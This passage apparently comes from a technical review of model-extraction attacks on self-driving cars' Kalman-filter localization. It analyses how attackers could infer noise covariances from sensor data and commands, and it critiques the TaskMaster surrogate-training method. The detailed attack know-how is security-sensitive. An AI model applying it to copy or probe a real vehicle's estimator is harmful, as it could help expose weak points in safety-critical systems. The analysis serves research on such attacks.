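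Autocovariance least squares, a popular method, runs a deliberately untuned filter and infers the noise covariances from the correlations in the filter's innovations. *The Noise Covariances of Linear Gaussian Systems with Unknown Inputs* (2022), by the same group, shows that this method never has a unique solution when the inputs are unknown, even if one of the two covariances is known. The method needs a certain matrix to have full rank, and removing the unknown input makes that matrix lose rank. This is a limit of the method and not necessarily of the data, since the measurement-difference method did recover $Q$ in the example above.

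### Commands only

A car with a single state is enough to show what the controller adds to the problem. Let $x_k$ be the car's sideways offset from the centre of its lane, and let each command shift the car by $u_k$, so that $x_k = x_{k-1} + u_{k-1}$. The estimator predicts the shift from the command and corrects the prediction with a position measurement $z_k$:

$$\hat{x}_k = (1-K)(\hat{x}_{k-1} + u_{k-1}) + K z_k .$$

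The controller steers back towards the centre with $u_k = -L\hat{x}_k$, where $L$ is its gain. The attacker sees $z_k$ and $u_k$ but not $\hat{x}_k$. Since $\hat{x}_{k-1} = -u_{k-1}/L$, the estimate drops out of the equations, leaving

$$u_k = (1-K)(1-L)\,u_{k-1} - LK\, z_k .$$

Swapping $K$ and $L$ doesn't change this formula. An estimator gain of 0.5 with a controller gain of 0.8 produces the same commands as 0.8 with 0.5. The attacker can therefore find the two numbers but can't tell which is the estimator gain. By the steady-state formula above, $Q/R$ is 0.5 if $K = 0.5$ and 3.2 if $K = 0.8$, so a wrong guess puts the attacker's estimate of the ratio off by a factor of more than six.

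A self-driving car's filter predicts from its IMU rather than from its commands. Let $m_k$ be the separately measured shift, and suppose the attacker sees it too. The same substitution now gives

$$u_k = (1-K)\,u_{k-1} - L(1-K)\,m_{k-1} - LK\, z_k .$$

The factor in front of $u_{k-1}$ is $1-K$, so the estimator gain is identifiable, and $L$ follows from either of the other terms.

| Factor in the command formula | $K=0.5,\ L=0.8$ | $K=0.8,\ L=0.5$ |
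|---|---|---|
| Prediction from commands: previous command | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prediction from commands: position measurement | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Prediction from measured motion: previous command | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prediction from measured motion: measured motion | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Prediction from measured motion: position measurement | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The second formula works only if the measured motion differs from the commanded motion. If the car moved exactly as commanded and the sensor had no noise, $m_{k-1}$ would equal $u_{k-1}$. The attacker could then recover only the sum of their two factors, which is 0.1 in both columns. Wind, slopes, tyre slip and sensor errors create the differences that let the attacker separate the two gains. A follower who reconstructs the IMU signal from a smoothed path would lose much of this information.

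Knowing the planned path also helps the attacker. If the controller steers towards a moving reference $r_k$, so that $u_k = -L(\hat{x}_k - r_k)$, the command contains the term $L r_k$. The attacker can recover $L$ from this term as long as the reference keeps changing, even if the filter uses the commands in its predictions.

### Longer states and unknown controllers

With a single state and a linear controller, the attacker can recover $K$ without knowing the controller's form. Measured motion and position fixes affect the commands through the same estimate and controller, so the ratio of their effects is $(1-K)/K$ whether the controller is a single gain or has its own memory, like a PID loop. If $K$ is 0.5, a shift reported by the motion sensor affects the commands as strongly as an equal shift in a position fix, one step later. If $K$ is 0.8, it has a quarter of the effect.

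This shortcut does not directly apply to a real estimate, because the estimate has 16 values in Apollo and the car has only three commands. Each command combines several of the values, as the Stanley rule does with heading, position and speed, so the attacker has to find the weights of this combination together with the filter's gain matrix. In a linear system, replacing the estimate $\hat{x}$ by $T\hat{x}$ and the controller gain $L$ by $LT^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $T$, leaves the commands unchanged. An attacker who knows $F$, $B$ and $H$ can rule out most of these alternatives, because the equations of motion fix what each number in the state means. An attacker who also knows the controller can rule out the rest, but the ambiguities in $Q$ and $R$ remain.

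Some tuning parameters may not affect the commands. A controller that keeps a car in its lane does not use altitude, so the altitude entries of $R_G$ and $R_L^p$ can affect steering or speed only if altitude corrections also change other parts of the state, such as pitch or the accelerometer biases. On a flat road this effect should be small, and the attacker would need a lot of data to measure it.

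An attacker could try to narrow down the controller by assuming that its designers optimized some objective, as Apollo's steering regulator does. But Krishnamurthy (2025) points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that any increasing function of a decision-maker's objective leads to the same decisions, so the methods in that work return a set of possible objectives. The weights in a linear-quadratic regulator's objective have the same scale problem as $Q$ and $R$, since multiplying them all by one number leaves the steering unchanged. However, the attacker needs only the resulting steering rule to interpret the commands.

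### Inverse filtering

The follower sees roughly where the target is but not what its sensors measure. The closest mathematical treatment of this situation comes from radar research. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy (2019), in *How to Calibrate your Adversary's Capabilities?*, consider a drone whose operator knows its exact trajectory and watches how a hostile radar responds. The radar tracks the drone with a Kalman filter and acts on the resulting estimate. The operator wants to infer that estimate, a problem called inverse filtering.

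In the notation used here for the vehicle's filter, the operator knows the true state $x_k$, and the radar receives $z_k = Hx_k + v_k$, where $v_k$ is sensor noise with covariance $R$. The operator also knows $F$, $H$, $Q$ and $R$. The covariance of a Kalman filter does not depend on the measurements, so the operator can calculate all the radar's gains $K_k$ in advance. Putting the expression for $z_k$ into the radar's update gives

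$$\hat{x}_k = (I - K_kH)F\,\hat{x}_{k-1} + K_kH\,x_k + K_k v_k .$$

This has the form of an ordinary tracking problem. The hidden state is now the radar's estimate $\hat{x}_k$. The true position enters as a known input, and the process noise is $K_kv_k$, with covariance $K_kRK_k^{\top}$. (The paper prints this covariance without $R$, which is correct only if the sensor noise has unit covariance.) The radar's action provides the measurement,

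$$a_k = \phi_k\hat{x}_k + \varepsilon_k ,$$

where $\phi_k$ is the known rule from estimate to action and $\varepsilon_k$ is the error in observing the action. The operator can now run a second Kalman filter on these two equations. It predicts the radar's next estimate, compares the action that this estimate would cause with the one observed, and corrects the prediction.

With $F = H = 1$, $Q = 1$ and $R = 2$, the radar's gain settles at 0.5 and the variance of its position estimate at 1. If the radar's action equals its estimate and the operator observes that action with noise of variance 1, the variance of the operator's estimate of the radar's estimate settles at about 0.37. The operator can infer the radar's estimate more precisely than the radar can estimate the drone's position, because the operator knows the true position and only has to infer the radar's error.

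The observer can infer earlier estimates more accurately by waiting for later actions and using them to revise its inferences. Mattila, Lourenço and colleagues (2019) derived a smoother that does this in *What Did Your Adversary Believe?* They tested it on a system with three possible states and two possible actions over six time steps. Averaged over 1,000 runs, its error was lower than the inverse filter's at every step except the last, where the two are identical because no later actions are available. In such a discrete system, each step multiplies the number of estimates the observer has to consider by the number of possible sensor readings, so long recordings require approximations.

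Both methods recover estimates and take the tuning as given. Mattila and colleagues assume that the observer knows how the true state moves, how accurate the other side's sensor is, and how estimates lead to actions. They describe knowledge of the sensor as the strongest of these assumptions. Their method is also of little use to the command-only attacker, for whom the hard part is finding the tuning. That attacker already has the sensor readings, so once the tuning is known, they could calculate the target's estimate by running the same filter from the same starting point.

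### From estimates to parameters

Inverse filtering can also help estimate the parameters. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy use it to estimate $H$, the sensitivity of the radar's sensor, by maximum likelihood. For each candidate value of $H$, the observer calculates the gains the radar would have, runs the inverse filter, and calculates how probable the observed actions are. The estimate is the value that makes those actions most probable.

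With $R$ fixed and a single state, estimating $H$ is equivalent to estimating $R$. Dividing the measurement by $H$ turns it into a direct measurement of the state with variance $R/H^2$. For example, a sensitivity of 3 with a variance of 1 is equivalent to a sensitivity of 1 with a variance of 0.11. The method therefore estimates the kind of parameter a vehicle attacker wants.

Its guarantees require strong conditions: the observer must know the rest of the model, including $Q$ and the rule from estimate to action, and the system must be stable and identifiable. The best-fitting value then approaches the true one as the data grow. The search for that value can still stop at a local optimum, because the likelihood may have several peaks. The model also uses the same $H$ and $R$ for the real sensor and for the filter's calculations, so it does not cover a filter that its designers deliberately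 tuned to assume noise different from the real noise.

Even under these conditions, actions are much less informative than the radar's own measurements. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy simulated a single-state system over 1,000 steps with $F = 0.4$, $Q = 2$, $R = 1$ and an action noise variance of 1. They calculated the Cramér-Rao bound, the lowest variance any unbiased estimate of $H$ can have, for an observer who sees the measurements and for one who sees only the actions.

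| True $H$ | Bound from measurements | Bound from actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 0.0053 | 22 |
| 1.5 | 0.0012 | 0.037 | 31 |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 0.070 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.0046 | 0.336 | 73 |

The bound is inversely proportional to the length of the recording, so at $H = 3$ the observer of actions would need about 73 times as much data for the same precision. With only 1,000 steps, the standard error would be at least 0.58. Good sensors are harder to calibrate from outside because the filter already follows them closely. The filter gives a measurement about 36% of the weight at $H = 0.5$ and about 95% at $H = 3$, where improving the sensor further would hardly change the estimates.

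These ratios should not be applied directly to a car. Unlike the radar's observer, the command-only attacker sees the sensor readings, which should make the problem easier. But the attacker has many more parameters to find and may not know the controller. Still, the table suggests that a parameter can be identifiable in theory but require far more data than anyone is likely to collect.

### Inferring the state from commands alone

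*Unknown Input Observers Breaking Confidentiality of Controller States* (Breukelman and Sandberg, 2025) considers an eavesdropper who intercepts the commands a controller sends to a machine but doesn't know the machine's true state. The eavesdropper tries to recover the controller's internal state, which could include a position estimate. The paper gives conditions under which the error in the eavesdropper's estimate shrinks to zero exponentially.

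One of their two methods is a Kalman filter that models the machine and the controller together. It requires all the parameters of both, the noise statistics, and a controller in which sensor noise affects the commands immediately. The other, an unknown input observer, requires only the controller's parameters. It treats the sensor readings as unknown and cancels them by combining several successive commands. This works only if there are at least as many commands as measurements and no growing pattern of readings leaves the commands unchanged. A car has three commands, but its IMU alone supplies six measurements, so an eavesdropper without sensor data could not recover the full state this way. Both methods require parameters that a model extraction attack is meant to find.

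How much an observer can learn from the commands also depends on what the vehicle is doing. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026), in *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, simulated an aircraft that a neural network keeps close to a point on the ground. The observer knows the network and the aircraft's dynamics but sees only the steering commands, and it estimates position and velocity with a variant of the Kalman filter for nonlinear systems. The network learned to fly to the point and circle it. On a circle centred on the point, the bank angle is constant, so the commands don't show where on the circle the aircraft is. The observer's estimate diverged in 4,618 of 14,500 simulated flights (31.8%).

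The researchers then trained a second network with an added reward for being easy to track. At the end of the flights, the observer's mean position error was 12 metres for this network and 274 metres for the original. Excluding the flights in which the estimate diverged, the mean error for the original network was 22 metres. The second network did its main task almost as well, with a reward about 1% lower at the 80th percentile. It still flew roughly in a circle, but the circle was no longer centred on the point, so the commands varied around the loop.

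A car cruising along a straight road resembles the aircraft on its circle. Its commands hardly change and contain almost no information about how far along the road it is. Recordings with bends, changes of speed and temporary losses of satellite reception should be more useful for extraction than the same number of hours on a motorway.

### Learning a filter from data

An attacker who only wants a working copy may not need to identify $Q$ and $R$. After a Kalman filter with constant parameters has settled, its estimate is a fixed weighted sum of past measurements, with weights that shrink quickly as the measurements get older. A learning algorithm can fit these weights directly.

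*Online Learning of Kalman Filtering* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how closely a learner can match a Kalman filter without being given the dynamics or the noise covariances. The measure is regret, the learner's total squared error minus that of a Kalman filter with the correct model. For predicting the next measurement, the regret after $T$ steps grows no faster than $(\log T)^4$, so the average excess error per step goes to zero. The learner can check each prediction against the measurement that follows and adjust its weights by gradient descent.

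Ye and colleagues prove that for any learner that estimates the hidden state from measurements alone, there is a system on which its regret grows in proportion to $T$, so its average excess error never disappears. This is because systems with different $F$ and $H$ can produce the same measurements from different states, and no learner can estimate the states well for all of them.

Occasional noisy measurements of the full state solve the problem. If the learner gets one at a random moment in each block of $\tau$ steps, the regret over $T$ steps grows roughly as $\tau + \sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. With a million steps and blocks of 1,000, the learner would need 1,000 measurements. Ignoring constants, its total regret would be about 2,000, an average excess error of around 0.002 per step. The analysis assumes a linear system with constant parameters that is stable, either on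 its own or through feedback.

Unlike this learner, the attackers on a vehicle know $F$ and $H$ from physics, so the impossibility result does not apply to them directly. The full-access attacker also sees the target's estimate at every step, which is better than a noisy measurement of the true state for reproducing the target's errors. If the filter has constant gains, this attacker could fit the weights by ordinary regression without working out $Q$ or $R$.

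Such a copy would have limited uses because its weights would be tied to the target's sensors and update rates, and it would lack the covariances that engineers adjust when they change a sensor. The command-only attacker could fit a similar formula that predicts commands from sensor readings, but that formula would combine the estimator and the controller in one set of weights. A rival who wants only the estimator would still have to separate them. TaskMaster instead keeps the filter's equations and trains their covariances.

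## How the surrogate is trained

TaskMaster's surrogate is itself an error-state Kalman filter. Zhang and colleagues run its textbook equations over the recorded sensor data and adjust $Q$ and the $R$ matrices until the results match the target's. They treat the filter like a recurrent neural network, which also carries state from one input to the next.

The researchers also tried real recurrent networks, with poor results. According to Zhang's thesis, the main difficulty was handling the car's orientation. A filter uses the previous orientation to convert each acceleration from the car's axes to the map's. A recurrent network has no direct access to that orientation, so it would have to learn the conversion from data. Each extra layer in Zhang's design also added 705 trainable parameters. The ESKF already contains the conversion, so only the noise covariances have to be learned.

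### From the error to the covariances

The sensor readings arrive one at a time, and the surrogate processes them in order. The recordings contain about 50 IMU readings and 6.5 lidar results for each satellite fix, so a training sequence of 1,000 measurements has about 870 IMU readings, 113 lidar results and 17 satellite fixes.

For the full-access attacker, training minimizes the loss

$$L = \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert \hat{x}_i - \hat{x}'_i\right\rVert^2\right),$$

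where $\hat{x}_i$ is the surrogate's state after measurement $i$, $\hat{x}'_i$ is the target's, and $N$ is 1,000. The target's covariance $P$ does not appear because the attacker can't see it. This also causes a problem at the start of the sequence, which comes from the middle of a drive. The surrogate has to begin with a guess at $P$, and its gains will be slightly wrong until the effect of the guess fades.

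To reduce the loss, the attacker needs its derivative with respect to each unknown parameter. The filter consists of additions, multiplications and matrix inversions, which all have derivatives, so the chain rule applies. *Supervisory Measurement-Guided Noise Covariance Estimation* (2025), which estimates noise covariances by maximum likelihood, differentiates the Kalman equations line by line. For a linear filter, with $\partial$ for the derivative with respect to one parameter, $S_k = HP_kH^{\top}+R$ for the innovation's variance and $r_k$ for the innovation, the result is

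$$\partial P_k = F\,\partial\hat{P}_{k-1}F^{\top} + \partial Q, \qquad \partial S_k = H\,\partial P_k H^{\top} + \partial R,$$

$$\partial K_k = \partial P_k H^{\top}S_k^{-1} - P_kH^{\top}S_k^{-1}\,\partial S_k\, S_k^{-1},$$

$$\partial \hat{x}_k = (I-K_kH)F\,\partial\hat{x}_{k-1} + \partial K_k\, r_k .$$

In the earlier example, with a predicted variance of 4 and a satellite fix 1 metre to the left, a target with $R = 16$ moves its estimate 20 centimetres and a surrogate with $R = 1$ moves its estimate 80. The derivative of the surrogate's gain with respect to $R$ is $-4/(4+1)^2 = -0.16$. Gradient descent therefore raises $R$, since an increase of 0.1 would shorten the surrogate's move by about 1.6 centimetres and bring it closer to the target's.

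In the last equation, the innovation multiplies the change in gain, so a fix that agrees exactly with the prediction adds nothing to the derivative. The estimate would stay the same with any gain. The first term carries the effects of earlier fixes forward, and it shrinks at each update by the factor $I-K_kH$, which is 0.2 in the example.

TaskMaster computes the same derivatives using backpropagation through time, which stores the results of all 1,000 steps and then works backwards from the loss. This takes more memory, but a single backward pass gives the derivatives for every parameter.

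The logarithm does not change which covariances fit best. It divides the gradient by the current mean squared error, so the gradient does not shrink as the copy improves. Zhang and colleagues say this speeds up convergence. The gain may be small because their optimizer, Adam, already adjusts each step to the recent size of the gradient.

The loss adds quantities in different units. A heading difference of one degree changes the quaternion by about 0.009, so its squared error is less than a hundredth of that from a 10-centimetre position difference. Position and velocity therefore dominate the training, and orientation errors matter mainly when they cause position errors later.

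### Thirteen numbers instead of 252

Because covariance matrices are symmetric, only 138 of the 252 entries in $Q$ and the $R$ matrices are independent. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns further, to 13, by making assumptions about the noise.

The form of $Q$ comes from *Quaternion kinematics for the error-state Kalman filter* and depends on assumptions about the IMU. Gu and Zou (2026) state these assumptions in *Differentiable Filtering for Inertial Odometry* for a filter with the same 15-value error state. The noise in each accelerometer and gyroscope reading is independent of the noise in other readings and equally strong on all three axes. The biases follow random walks, changing by a small random amount at every step.

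The position block of $Q$ is zero because no noise acts on position directly. In *T-ESKF* (2025), a filter for navigation with a camera and an IMU, the rate of change of the position error equals the velocity error, and noise enters only the equations for velocity, orientation and the two biases.

Equal noise on all axes makes $Q$ independent of the car's orientation. The accelerometer's noise has covariance $\sigma_a^2 I_3$ in the car's axes. If $C$ is the rotation from the car's axes to the map's, the covariance in the map's axes is

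$$C\,(\sigma_a^2 I_3)\,C^{\top} = \sigma_a^2\,CC^{\top} = \sigma_a^2 I_3 .$$

If one axis were noisier than the others, this simplification would fail and $Q$ would change whenever the car turned.

The velocity and bias terms depend differently on the time step $\Delta t$. An error in one acceleration reading lasts for one step and changes the velocity by the error times $\Delta t$, so the variance of that change is $\sigma_a^2\Delta t^2$. The biases are modeled as random walks, whose variance grows in proportion to elapsed time, so their terms contain $\Delta t$ rather than $\Delta t^2$.

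The diagonal form of the $R$ matrices is an assumption about the sensors, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as universal. They cite Baidu's paper as support, but the filter in that paper allows correlated lidar errors.

Such correlations are plausible on ordinary roads. Suppose the lidar match on a straight street has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres across the street and 50 centimetres along it. If the street runs north-east, the covariance in north and east coordinates is

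$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.126 & 0.124\\ 0.124 & 0.126 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Setting the off-diagonal entries to zero leaves a standard deviation of about 36 centimetres in every direction. The surrogate would then give the lidar far too little weight in the direction across the street, where accuracy matters most for staying in lane.

### Separate updates for Q and R

Zhang and colleagues divide the unknowns into two groups, $Q$ and the three $R$ matrices. They update one group while holding the other constant, then swap. They say each group should have its own learning rate, which sets the size of a training step, because the groups differ in dimensions and in how often the filter uses them.

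They relate this scheme to expectation maximization (EM), a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables, which for a Kalman filter are the true states. EM alternates between estimating the hidden variables with the current parameters and choosing the parameters that make the data most probable given those estimates. TaskMaster resembles EM only in that it alternates between two updates. Both updates reduce the same squared error, and neither estimates the true states.

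The published algorithm may alternate between $Q$ and the $R$ matrices in name only. Each pass over the data computes the loss once and uses it to update first $Q$ and then the $R$ matrices. Because the loss isn't recomputed between these updates, they amount to a single update with two learning rates.

Those learning rates limit how far training can move the parameters. The rate for $Q$ starts at $10^{-3}$ and falls in stages to $10^{-6}$, and the rate for the $R$ matrices is a hundred times smaller throughout. A step in Adam is rarely much larger than the learning rate, so with one update per pass and at most 200 passes, each standard deviation in $Q$ can move by about 0.014 in total and each entry of $R$ by about 0.00014.

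These distances are enough for one of the study's two targets, the researchers' own textbook ESKF, whose $R$ values are around 0.00001. They might not be enough for another filter. For example, a satellite fix with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres has a variance of 0.01 square metres, about 70 times the distance that an entry of $R$ can move. Lowering $Q$ would partly compensate, since the gains depend only on the ratios between $Q$ and $R$, but $Q$ cannot move far either. The published method therefore refines a good starting guess. Zhang and colleagues say in one place that the starting values are random and in another that they come from existing work.

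Gu and Zou avoid this limit by having a neural network in their filter compute the logarithm of each measurement's standard deviation. Equal steps in the logarithm multiply the standard deviation by equal factors, so it can change by orders of magnitude in a reasonable number of steps. The standard deviation also stays positive, whereas Zhang and colleagues need a check to stop the entries of $R$ from becoming negative.

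### Training on commands

The command-only attacker and the follower do not see the target's state, so they can't compute the loss above. Zhang and colleagues place a surrogate controller after the surrogate estimator and compute a loss by comparing the controller's outputs with the target's. The derivative of this loss passes back through the controller to the estimate, and from there to $Q$ and $R$.

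This requires a controller with usable derivatives. Zhang and colleagues rule out Apollo's linear-quadratic regulator for steering because software solves its Riccati equation by iteration, which they describe as not differentiable. They use the Stanley rule instead. With $k_s$ at 1 per second, a speed of 10 metres per second and an offset of half a metre, its derivative with respect to the offset is

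$$\frac{\partial\delta_k}{\partial e} = \frac{k_s v_k}{v_k^2 + k_s^2e^2} = \frac{10}{100.25} \approx 0.1 \text{ radians per metre.}$$

Moving the estimated position 10 centimetres sideways therefore changes the steering angle by about 0.6 degrees. When the car stands still, the derivative is zero, so the steering angle contains no information about the size of the offset.

The Riccati equation is less of an obstacle than they suggest, because it does not involve the estimator's noise covariances. Software can compute the regulator's gains, which are the derivatives of the steering with respect to the estimated deviations, and an attacker could then treat them as constants at each step. The better reason for choosing the Stanley rule is that it has a single parameter, which the attacker can train along with the filter, while an outsider does not know the regulator's objective or vehicle model.

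The controller has three outputs: position $p$, heading $d$ and acceleration $a$. The loss combines their mean squared errors, $E_p$, $E_d$ and $E_a$:

$$L = \lambda_p\log E_p + \lambda_d\log E_d + \lambda_a\log E_a .$$

The main experiments use $\lambda_p = 100$, $\lambda_a = 1$ and $\lambda_d = 0.1$, though Zhang settles on 100, 1 and 1 in the thesis passage that compares weights. Zhang and colleagues chose a large $\lambda_p$ because training converged faster, which they attribute to the much larger numerical values of position.

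This explanation does not fit the loss. Expressing position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies $E_p$ by 10,000, but this only adds the constant $\lambda_p\log 10{,}000$ to the loss and leaves the gradient unchanged. The weights therefore only set priorities and do not correct for units. With the weights used in the main experiments, reducing $E_p$ by 1% lowers the loss as much as reducing $E_a$ by 63% or dividing $E_d$ by more than 20,000.

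Training on commands therefore fits the surrogate almost entirely to the position output, which may be a map coordinate rather than a real command. Heading, the output closest to a steering command, has hardly any influence.

In TaskMaster, the next sensor readings always come from the recording, so the surrogate's commands do not affect anything later in the sequence. In a moving car, a steering command changes the car's path and therefore the next readings. A heading error of 1 degree at 10 metres per second, for example, displaces the car by 17 centimetres after a second. Zhang and colleagues say that feeding the outputs back would amplify errors caused by the inexact controller. They call this training non-recurrent, but the filter inside the surrogate still has to carry its state and covariance from one step to the next.

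### A stand-in for Apollo's anomaly filter

Apollo has a module between the estimator and the controller that Zhang and colleagues call an anomaly filter. When the estimate is too noisy to steer by, this module corrects it with other information. Baidu has not published the module's source code, so the researchers replace the module with a small neural network, which they train together with the surrogate estimator. The network has five layers, each with 16 neurons, one for each value in the state. Each layer's weights start as the identity matrix, which should pass the estimate through unchanged.

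A network built exactly as they describe would not do that. Its activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so positive map coordinates would pass through but a negative velocity or quaternion component would be lost. Training could hardly correct this, because the learning rate starts at $10^{-9}$ and falls from there. Over 200 updates, a weight could change by about $4\times10^{-8}$. That change comes to about 1.5 centimetres when multiplied by a map coordinate of 400,000 metres, and is negligible when multiplied by a velocity.

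The network's design would also limit what it could learn at a higher rate, because its only input is the current state. It can't use the other information that Apollo's module uses or compare the current estimate with earlier ones.

### What depends on the target's structure

| Part of the method | What the attacker relies on |
|---|---|
| Prediction and update equations | The target is an ESKF with the same state and the same updates |
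| $F$, $B$ and $H$ | Physics and the types of sensor, which are public |
| $Q$ with four parameters | The target's engineers kept the textbook form |
| Constant, diagonal $R$ matrices | The target does not recompute $R$ or allow for correlated errors |
| Surrogate controller | The planned path and workable gains, but not the type of controller |
| Stand-in for the anomaly filter | Such a module exists and depends mainly on the current state |

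If an assumption about the filter is wrong, training still produces values for $Q$ and $R$, but they partly compensate for the missing structure. For example, if the target gives outlying satellite fixes less weight and the surrogate treats all fixes alike, training may raise $R_G$ for every fix to reduce the effect of the outliers.

Adding the outlier test to the surrogate would not fully solve this. The test can reveal the absolute scale of the covariances, but it accepts or rejects each fix using a threshold, and a tiny change in $R$ almost never changes the outcome. The derivative of the decision is therefore zero, so gradient descent can't use the test to learn the scale unless the attacker replaces the threshold with a smooth function.

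### Classical system identification

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TaskMaster is a form of system identification, but they argue that existing methods, which they divide into four families, do not suit a vehicle's ESKF.

| Family | How it finds the parameters | Objection by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Revises a probability distribution over the parameters as data arrive | The optimal estimate may be impossible to compute |
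| Maximum likelihood, including EM | Looks for the values that best explain the measurements | Slow |
| Covariance matching | Checks by simulation whether the statistics are consistent | Less accurate |
| Correlation | Adjusts the filter until its prediction errors look like white noise | The errors are not always white noise, even in the best filter |

They also reject plain maximum likelihood because, they say, it assumes that the output depends only on the current input. Maximum likelihood for Kalman filters doesn't make this assumption, since the filter's state summarizes the past and the likelihood of each new measurement follows from the innovation and its variance. *Supervisory Measurement-Guided Noise Covariance Estimation* computes its likelihood this way, through the filter's recursion. Speed is also a weak objection, since TaskMaster's own training took nearly four hours for a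 sequence of 1,000 measurements.

A better reason to look elsewhere is that these methods normally estimate the real noise, not the values the manufacturer chose.

Grey-box identification can fit the target's output instead. It keeps a system's known equations and fits only the unknown constants, much as TaskMaster does. Zhang's thesis compares TaskMaster with a general-purpose grey-box tool in Matlab, which recovered $Q$ about as well but $R$ far less accurately. Zhang attributes the difference to the nonlinear operations in the update step. He tested only this off-the-shelf tool because he judged that building a version for this filter would take too much work.

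### Differentiable filters

TaskMaster most closely resembles the differentiable filters used in robotics, which are Kalman filters or similar estimators that researchers train by passing gradients through the filter's equations. *How to Train Your Differentiable Filter* (Kloss, Martius and Bohg, 2020) reviews earlier examples such as Backprop KF, which trains a neural network to extract measurements from camera images. In the researchers' own filters, $Q$ and $R$ are either constants, as in TaskMaster, or computed by a neural network at each step. To allow for correlated errors, the researchers write a covariance as $LL^{\top}$, where $L$ is a triangular matrix, and train the entries of $L$. This always gives a valid covariance.

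Kloss and colleagues assume that the true trajectory is available for training. If an attacker used the target's estimates instead, the Kloss filter with constant noise and a squared-error loss would be almost the same as TaskMaster for the full-access attacker. Zhang and colleagues do not cite this line of work. Their main additions to it are the surrogate controller and the use of another filter as the reference.

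The surrogate can be trained on the true trajectory for accuracy or on the target's estimates for fidelity. Either way, the trained covariances don't have to equal those of the real noise. Kloss and colleagues describe an earlier filter that did better when its parts were trained together, presumably because training overestimated the process noise.

The reference also limits the choice of loss. Kloss and colleagues test a second loss, the negative log-likelihood of the true state given the filter's estimate and covariance. With $\varepsilon$ for the error and $P$ for the covariance, each step contributes

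$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log\lvert P\rvert + \varepsilon^{\top}P^{-1}\varepsilon\right).$$

This loss penalizes a filter whose covariance is too small or too large for its errors. It would mislead an attacker, because the attacker's $\varepsilon$ is the difference between surrogate and target. As the surrogate improved, $\varepsilon$ would approach zero, and the loss would push $P$ towards zero too, whatever the target's covariance was. Squared error is safer, but it does not check $P$ directly.

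Later work applies the same principle to other filters and training methods. *Robust Unscented Kalman Filtering via Recurrent Meta-Adaptation of Sigma-Point Weights* (2026) applies backpropagation through time to the unscented Kalman filter, which represents uncertainty with a set of sample points instead of linearizing the equations. This supports Zhang and colleagues' expectation that their method would work with other Kalman-type filters.

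Gu and Zou backpropagate over a much shorter time, stopping the gradient at the end of each window of 100 IMU readings. They reset position, velocity and orientation to reference values before each window. The gradient therefore captures how a covariance affects one update but not how the effect builds up over later ones. They also first train their network without the filter, because training both together from random values can be unstable. A full-access attacker could use similar resets because the target's state is visible, but a command-only attacker could not.

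*Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) may be more relevant to a production filter. At every step, its neural network uses the filter's statistics to compute new covariances as bounded corrections to user-supplied baselines. Such a surrogate could in principle imitate a target that keeps recomputing $R$, like the filter in Baidu's paper. The attacker would still need sensible baselines and would have many more parameters to train, which would probably require much longer recordings.

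A manufacturer can also use these methods on its own cars if it has reference positions more accurate than the filter's. The resulting covariances suit its own sensors from the start. As this becomes easier, manufacturers gain less from copying a competitor's tuning.

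## How the quality of a copy is measured

An attacker looking for the target's weak points needs a copy that makes the same mistakes, while a rival who wants a better estimator has no use for those mistakes. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defined separate goals for these two cases, and Zhang and colleagues adopted them for vehicles.

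### From classifiers to estimators

The definitions of copy quality were written for classifiers, which assign each input a label. Functional equivalence, the strictest goal, requires the copy and target to give identical outputs on every possible input. Fidelity is the probability that the two agree on inputs from a chosen distribution, and accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the true label.

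Jagielski and colleagues rejected a stricter goal, recovering the exact weights, because different networks can compute the same function. For example, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving those out of it doesn't change the output of a common type of network. Similarly, multiplying $Q$, $R$ and the initial covariance of a Kalman filter by the same number doesn't change its state estimates.

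An estimator's input is the whole drive so far, including the starting state and covariance. Functional equivalence therefore requires the same estimate at every step of every possible drive. This is hard to check for neural networks, even when both sets of weights are known. Two linear Kalman filters with the same $F$, $B$ and $H$ and no outlier test are functionally equivalent if they start from the same estimate and have the same gains at every step.

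Fidelity needs a tolerance, because two continuous estimates are almost never exactly equal. One version is

$$\Pr\left(\lVert \hat{x}_k - \hat{x}'_k\rVert \le \varepsilon\right),$$

where $\hat{x}_k$ is the copy's estimate, $\hat{x}'_k$ is the target's and $\varepsilon$ might be 10 centimetres. The probability is over the steps of a chosen set of drives. For accuracy, the true state replaces $\hat{x}'_k$. If the target drifts 30 centimetres to the left in a tunnel, a faithful copy does too, and an accurate one doesn't.

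Zhang and colleagues use the parameter error as a measure of fidelity and the state error as a measure of the accuracy the attacker wants. But the state error compares the copy with the target, so by the definitions above it measures fidelity. They also judge the state error against the centimetre-level accuracy that self-driving cars need, but that requirement limits how far an estimate can be from the true state.

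A copy's position error and its distance from the target limit each other. Suppose the target's root-mean-square position error is 5 centimetres. If the root-mean-square difference between the copy's position estimates and the target's is 1 metre, the copy's error must be between 95 centimetres and 1.05 metres. If that difference is 5 centimetres, the copy's error can be anything from zero to 10 centimetres.

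### Parameter error

The parameter error of a recovered value $\hat\theta$ is

$$\mathrm{PER} = \frac{\lvert\hat\theta - \theta\rvert}{\lvert\theta\rvert},$$

where $\theta$ is the true value. A variance of 2 recovered as 2.2 gives an error of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues average over the entries of each matrix and then over $Q$ and the three $R$ matrices. They can compute the result only for the textbook filter they wrote themselves, because Apollo's parameters are unknown.

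Because of the scale ambiguity, a perfect copy can have a large parameter error. For example, the error is 9 if all its covariances are ten times too large. Dividing all the covariances by one of them before comparing would remove this problem, but not the other ambiguities in $Q$.

The error is also larger for overestimates than for underestimates by the same factor. It is 9 for a covariance ten times too large but only 0.9 for one ten times too small. The absolute logarithm, $|\ln(\hat\theta/\theta)|$, would be 2.3 in both cases.

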